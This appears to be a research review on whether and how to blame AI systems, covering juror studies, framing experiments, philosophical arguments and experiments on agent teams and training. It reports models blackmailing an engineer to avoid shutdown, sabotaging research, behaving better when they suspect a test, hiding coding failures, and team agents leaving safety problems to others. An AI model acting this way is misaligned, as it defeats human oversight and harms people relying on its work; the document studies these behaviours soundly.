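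### From mock jurors to real ones

The participants each read a paragraph alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to reach a verdict together. A victim's lawyer would presumably tell the jury that the machine's actions were the company's actions, which might keep much of the blame from shifting away from the company. The company's lawyer would argue that the victim was at fault, which might shift more blame away from the company.

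The first round is also artificial because a real verdict form has no line for the AI system. Real jurors may never work out a separate share of blame for it, so the experiment may have created the share that it later removed. The Florida jury's percentages in the Autopilot case, for example, don't show whether any jurors privately blamed the software.

The participants were also unusual. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, and the screening questions required careful reading. The researchers paid a bonus for the most persuasive explanations, which may have encouraged jurors to find new arguments for changing their figures.

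None of this bears on whether AI systems deserve blame. The legal test that participants learned doesn't require the party at fault to understand moral reasons, so a juror could give a chatbot 15% of the fault and mean only that it performed worse than it should have. Appealing to the community's practice, as in one reading of Strawson, doesn't settle the question either, because nearly two-thirds of the jurors gave the machine no fault.

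### Humans, companies and robots

Earlier experiments help explain why so many people leave the machine out when assigning blame. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one of 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants then rated Jarvis on seven-point scales.

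The ratings depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on what kind of agent he was. Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee or the company. To test whether they meant this loosely, Stuart and Kneer also offered them "had information" and the word "knew" in quotation marks, but participants did not prefer these for the robot. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less.

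Strangely, participants in Stuart and Kneer's experiment blamed Jarvis, a farming company's robot, less when pollution made people ill than when rain prevented the illness. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after a real injury people look for a responsible human instead of blaming the robot. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants rated only Jarvis and not the company. The drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't, so the result needs replication.

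In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans how wrong it would be for various AI systems and other entities to harm a person, and how far each would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. They averaged the two answers into a moral agency score from 0 to 100. Among the 14 AI systems, a Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest at 23 and a self-driving Tesla highest at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. All 14 scored far below both a corporation and an adult human, who scored 94.

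These scores measure something broader than the capacity to understand moral reasons. Participants rated Meta's game-playing program CICERO the best of the 14 at planning and self-control, but gave it a fairly low score for moral agency. The Tesla may have scored highest simply because a car can kill someone.

How people assign blame also depends on whether they must divide a fixed total. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that participants who thought it possible to blame a machine blamed the AI system about as much as its designer and its user. They rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the machine without blaming anyone else less. Mock jurors had to assign percentages that added up to 100, so any blame they gave the AI system left less for people and companies.

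### Whether delegating to a machine hides the delegator

When the German airline Air Berlin collapsed in 2017 and fares rose, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl tested this claim in a 2019 experiment with 149 people at a German university, reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021).

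Participants solved logic puzzles, and then each decided whether a stranger's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for half of them and, for the rest, a program that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The strangers could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4, for each possible choice and outcome.

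When the answer was wrong, strangers in the machine group gave an average of 13.0 units to people who had delegated and 8.5 to people who had relied on their own work. In the human group, the figures were 8.3 and 7.3, a difference that could be due to chance. People who delegated to a machine thus seemed to receive some leniency, worth only about 44 cents. The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests, because Feier and colleagues tested each group separately and did not report whether the effect of delegating differed significantly between the groups. Participants also did not delegate to the machine significantly more often than to a person.

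More recent work points the other way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a morally serious mistake by a team of two. Participants assigned a human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as that human. The proposed explanation is that people see the AI as less autonomous, so they treat the human as the one who had discretion. This resembles the moral crumple zone, although here onlookers themselves blame the nearest person.

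The two results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. In the German experiment, people compared a decision-maker who delegated a task with one who did it personally. In the team studies, they compared a human teammate with a machine. People can assign half the blame to a human teammate, and they may assign less to a machine. Someone who hands over a task entirely may still look less involved than someone who did it badly.

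In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to a scenario with a human and an AI system lowered the average blame rating for the human from 50 to 36 but did not change the rating for the AI system. A news report that mentions only a user and a chatbot may therefore lead readers to blame the user more than they would if it also mentioned the developer.

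### Systems that explain themselves

Many regulators want AI systems to explain their decisions so that people can trace responsibility to whoever built them. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can have the opposite effect. It starts from Scanlon's view that we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. A system that explains its decision afterwards appears to give its reasons, so people may blame the system when those reasons are bad and give less thought to its developer.

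Explanations of an AI system's decisions can also shift blame to the people it assesses. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application and shows the applicant that she would have succeeded with £2,000 less debt. She may seem to have had control over the result, although she didn't choose the rule and may have had no way to know it. Lima and colleagues worry that developers could exploit this impression to avoid responsibility.

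The argument draws on evidence that people blame algorithms, but it does not experimentally compare systems that explain themselves with systems that don't. How an explanation affects blame probably depends on what it says. "I judged this applicant to be unreliable" encourages people to argue with the machine, whereas "the bank rejects anyone whose debts exceed half their income" directs them to the bank's policy and therefore to the people who can change it.

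### Changing only the words

People who object to describing AI systems as agents often predict that such language will protect companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, warns that talk of what "the AI decided" subtly shifts where people think control lies. The prediction is plausible because wording affects how people judge accidents caused by humans. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, readers assigned more blame and financial liability to a woman at a restaurant when the text said she "toppled the candle" than when it said "the candle toppled".

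Experiments on AI have given mixed results. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described the making of an artwork in two ways, presenting the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist itself. Readers of the second version gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, as critics would expect. But they also gave more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. If the same happened with a harmful chatbot, agentic wording would lead people to blame the user less and the developer more. However, the two versions differed in more than their verbs, and a reader could reasonably infer from the second that the human artist had done less.

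Petersen and Almor (2025) asked directly about the company's responsibility in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. Their 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a cure that put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. Petersen and Almor conclude that the first, agentive version made readers hold the company less responsible, and they call such language dangerous.

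The average ratings do not support this conclusion. Readers of the agentic version rated the company's responsibility at 72 out of 100 on average, and readers of the other version rated it at 69. The reported effect appears only in a statistical model that takes into account each student's experience with AI. Such a model can reveal a pattern that is not visible in the averages, especially when ratings are as unevenly spread as these. But an effect that depends on the choice of model, in a small sample of students with little experience of AI, is weak evidence for a general warning.

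A larger experiment found no clear effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages of edited articles about language models or recommendation systems. Where one version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", the other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the company and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

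With both technologies combined, the results favoured the hypothesis that wording had no effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on the company's ranking but were inconclusive about the AI system's. Another group, who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, became much more negative about AI's effect on society, so a single reading session can change some opinions. But these articles did not clearly change the responsibility rankings either, so the experiment did not show that those rankings are easy to change. Ranking three parties is also a coarse measure, since a reader could blame the company much less and still rank it first.

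Petersen and Almor changed the description of the accident itself, while Hou and colleagues changed what people read beforehand and then described the harms to everyone in the same way. Neither experiment tested whether people blame a company differently when an account of a real event, such as the Hugging Face breach, presents the AI as the agent rather than focusing on the company.

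## Proposals to blame AI systems and experiments that give them duties

Nearly two-thirds of the mock jurors gave the AI system no fault at all. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that people have some reason to blame such systems all the same. They think List's plan to back AI systems with assets or insurance leaves out much of how people keep one another in line, since a reckless driver usually meets with anger long before any fine arrives. As machines take over more of the driving and more of the care of the elderly, people will have to decide whether to extend this habit to the machines. The argument runs as follows:

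1. Blaming people serves several valuable functions, such as changing behaviour and registering a protest.
2. If blaming things of a certain kind would serve enough of these functions, people have some reason to blame them.
3. Blaming AI systems would serve enough of them.
4. So people have some reason to blame AI systems.

"Some reason" means what philosophers call a pro tanto reason, a reason for an action that other reasons can outweigh. Someone can therefore accept the conclusion and still decide, after a particular accident, to blame only the manufacturer.

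Altehenger and Menges don't define blame, but they count open anger, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone on social media as examples. They distinguish whether it makes sense to blame a system from whether the system is blameworthy. Their argument covers only agents in a minimal sense, which they take from List. Such an agent has states that represent how things are and states that set its goals, and it can act on both. They assume that many existing AI systems qualify. Toddlers and many animals also qualify, so meeting this standard doesn't settle whether an agent is at fault.

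### What a machine must be able to do

The further abilities a system needs depend on what the blame is meant to achieve.

| Function of blame | What the system needs | Altehenger and Menges's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | The capacity to suffer harm from blame | Fails, and has no value anyway |
| Changing behaviour | The ability to recognise blame and learn from it | Possible in principle |
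| Moral conversation | For a real exchange, the ability to explain itself and understand a challenge | Not yet, but people can discuss its conduct with each other |
| Protest | Objectionable priorities that show in its conduct | Works |
| Signalling one's values | The same | Works |
| Managing relationships | The ability to make decisions and reliably follow standards | Works |

Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. A pedestrian who calls this outrageous makes it clear that pedestrians matter, whether or not the car understands. They point out that people also still condemn American slaveholders and German Nazis, who can no longer hear or answer the charge.

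The comparison with the dead is weakened by the fact that slaveholders could understand moral reasons when they acted, whereas the car presumably never could. A pedestrian can also object to the car's priorities without blaming the car. If a bus timetable left drivers no time to stop at crossings, residents would protest against the timetable but blame the company that drew it up.

The case for managing relationships is better. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system doing the job of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. Its most important duty is to draw up the staff plan with great care. It does this well for a long time, then starts to prioritize searching the internet for deals, and its faulty plans cause quarrels and dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order a new one. Following Scanlon, Altehenger and Menges count this as blame, because the users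 had expectations of the system and withdrew their trust when it failed to meet them.

People already respond to bad software this way, and it's hard to see why they shouldn't. But someone who takes Strawson's objective attitude towards a machine can respond the same way, so blaming AI systems in this broad sense would change very little. Resenting them and demanding an answer would be a real change, but Altehenger and Menges accept that the systems of 2024 could not give one.

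In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) argues that people can hold machines responsible in some senses but not in others. Floridi and Sanders widened the concept of a moral agent to include software, whereas Tigard asks how people hold others responsible and toward whom or what they should direct those practices. He thinks people could sanction and correct a machine, and that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, might produce machines that respond to blame. He concedes that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to each other.

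Tigard also says that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. They may start to fail well before that point, because a system that behaves well only under observation gives people few occasions to correct it. OpenAI's models already behaved better when they identified a situation as a possible test.

### Blame that nobody deserves

Many philosophers think it is wrong to blame anyone who doesn't deserve it. Altehenger and Menges reply that undeserved blame is unfair to people because it harms them at least a little. Blame would harm a machine only if it caused painful experiences, frustrated a desire, set back an interest or made the machine's existence worse. They doubt that blame does any of this to current AI systems. If they are right, nobody wrongs these systems by blaming them undeservedly.

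This reply makes it harder to answer another objection, that blame without desert is only training. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways in which a machine could learn from blame. It could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it where appropriate, or it could learn directly from a large database of blaming responses. Companies already handle bug reports in the first way. Either would have satisfied Schlick, who judged blame by its effect on behaviour. Anyone who thinks blame holds its target at fault will say that both are only feedback, even if the feedback is worded as blame.

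Blame also trains people, as a defender could answer, but a parent who scolds a child for hitting hopes the child will stop because hitting hurts others. A machine that learns from complaints may learn only to avoid them. A coding agent could avoid complaints by running the tests or by hiding the failures better, and hiding them may be easier.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can reproach a system that neither suffers nor cares. Altehenger and Menges say the reproach can be for the bystanders. They imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers before everyone else. A diner who objects on the spot shows the customers kept waiting that someone is on their side, and the robot's designer may be far away. This is their best case, because support given a week later would be worth less. But the diner could give the same support by saying "This is racist, get the manager", which also brings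 in somebody who can change how the robot works.

### Who escapes when the machine takes the blame

Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may let its designer or manufacturer off too easily. They reply that this risk is sometimes a good enough reason to blame only the people, that sometimes no person is at fault, and that blaming the machine is sometimes worthwhile despite that risk, as it might be in the restaurant case.

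The second reply assumes that the blamer already knows that no person was at fault. After the crash in Tempe, the NTSB took twenty months to publish its account of Uber's decisions, and anyone who had already decided that the car was to blame would have had less reason to wait for it. People also escape more blame when there is a fixed amount to divide, as there was for the mock jurors. The danger is therefore greatest in courtrooms that divide fault by percentage and in headlines that name only one culprit.

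### Responsibility without blame

Another objection is that retraining a model corrects its behavior better than reproach does. A user's rebuke rarely has any effect after the conversation ends, while a developer can retrain the model for everyone. Developers may still learn from the rebuke what to fix, but a plain description of what the model did is more useful for that than a condemnation.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that blame works well even on people. She assumes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, and she argues that responsibility has two main aims, both of which serve cooperation. It is meant to get people to behave responsibly, so that they do less harm, and to get those who do harm to repair it. She argues that blame often frustrates both aims. It can teach people to care more about avoiding censure than about avoiding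 harm, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine.

Her main example, from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. In its early days the company punished individual workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so they hid small faults until they grew large. Toyota later welcomed reports of faults and looked for their causes in the whole process, and the quality of its cars improved greatly. Waller says errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. But the lesson also applies to a coding agent whose graders penalise it for admitting that a test failed, since it may learn to hide failures.

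Gogoshin recommends replacing blame with what Waller calls take-charge responsibility, which means willingly taking control of a project and managing its consequences. In her view, people with a legitimate stake in an AI system should know what it does and how often it fails before anyone deploys it. They should also agree to its use, a choice that pedestrians in Tempe did not get. She leaves open exactly who counts as a stakeholder, which would be the hardest thing to agree on in practice. She also allows that people may still want to hold one another to account for mistakes. Although blame makes people defensive, a company that ran a hacking test without its usual monitoring should still face criticism.

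### A safety lead for a team of agents

Researchers can study role responsibility by giving an AI agent a duty and observing what it does, without first deciding whether machines deserve blame. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using teams of Claude agents whose safety goal conflicted with a business goal.

In one task, a project manager and eight coders, all AI agents, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could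 treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

Single agents favoured safety much more than teams running on the same model did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases on average than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation and attract readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour as a single agent was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a team.

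Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the runs. In the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice missed cases, or try to fix what they noticed. Some agents said that fixing the problem was another agent's job, and others argued that it didn't need fixing. When people do less because others could act, psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility. Altehenger and Menges expected a well-programmed machine to avoid the human habit of looking for fault elsewhere when blamed. These agents had not been blamed, but some still left problems to others.

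The researchers tried several remedies, running most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, often worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document of safety requirements written by the project manager. The table gives the estimated gains over an ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points.

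| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the recommender could both be due to chance. A safety lead alone therefore does not solve the problem in every setting.

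On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about three-quarters of the lead's benefit. This suggests that the lead helped mainly because one agent had the job of checking. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the lead helped, because the researchers assigned the leads at random but only observed the checking. They also told the model that read the transcripts how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgments, though it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained little of the difference.

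A higher safety score is not always better, since treating every patient, at $4,000 each, would catch every case. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target. This is reasonable for studying teams, but it doesn't show that a hospital would choose that balance. They also tested only Claude models.

In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. The researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command and gave it authority over the team. Another model rated the Opus 4.1 teams' proposals as more ethical than a single agent's. Uber's test division, by contrast, had made its head of operations the safety manager as well.

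These results support giving agents specific duties and the authority to carry them out, but they are not evidence that a safety lead deserves blame when it fails. If a lead let through a program that missed ten cases, the researchers could rewrite its instructions or add a second check, and resenting the lead would not help them choose. The lead also had its duty only because a person decided that the team should have a safety lead. A company that leaves out this role after learning that its teams need it has neglected its own duty.

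### Training on reasons

Several philosophers think blame improves people by making them more sensitive to moral reasons. Developers can give a model reasons in training without blaming it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference these reasons make.

In fictional office dilemmas, some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

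The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were nothing like the tests, but they worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

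The experiment supports teaching models reasons, but it is poor support for blaming them. Nobody reproached the model for blackmail, and the best dataset contained only good advice to other people, so the training was closer to moral education than to blame. The experiment also doesn't show that the model understood the reasons, since text that discusses values might make a law-abiding character easier to imitate.

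Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with small and mid-sized models and a few invented scenarios. They don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating before the Hugging Face breach, so better moral instruction might not have prevented the breach.

Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one version of a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on documents about badly behaved ones. The two versions scored about the same on realistic tests of how they acted as chatbots and as agents. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of their documents survived later training. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say which difference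 explains the results.

Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has also urged caution. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters for moral agency as well as safety, because if an employee learned not to lie to customers but saw nothing wrong with lying to suppliers, we would doubt that she understood why lying was wrong. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so even an admirable explanation may reveal less about why a model acted.

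### Telling a model that it matters

Addressing a model as a moral subject can mean telling it what it owes others or what others owe it. Suleyman (2026), who leads Microsoft's AI work, objects in *A warning about 'model welfare'* to telling a model what others owe it. He points out that Anthropic wrote the constitution with Claude as its main reader and tells Claude in it that it may be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally. He argues that a highly capable system trained this way would act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people might be unable to control it.

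Suleyman's warning does not count against appointing a safety lead, because an agent can have a duty to check a program without being told anything about its own welfare. The warning is more of a problem for blame as a moral conversation. A person who is blamed can offer an excuse, complain of unfair treatment or accuse the accuser. A developer who wanted a model to take a full part in such conversations would have to train it to do the same, and a model that can argue that its treatment is unfair is close to what Suleyman fears.

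Some evidence counts against a simple version of his prediction. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The model in that scenario uses blackmail to prevent its shutdown, so this training made it less likely to resist human control in at least one way. But the experiment did not separate the effects of the constitution's passages about Claude's moral status from those of its passages about good conduct. A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same documents, but with the passages about moral status removed for one copy, and compare how the copies respond to an order to shut down.
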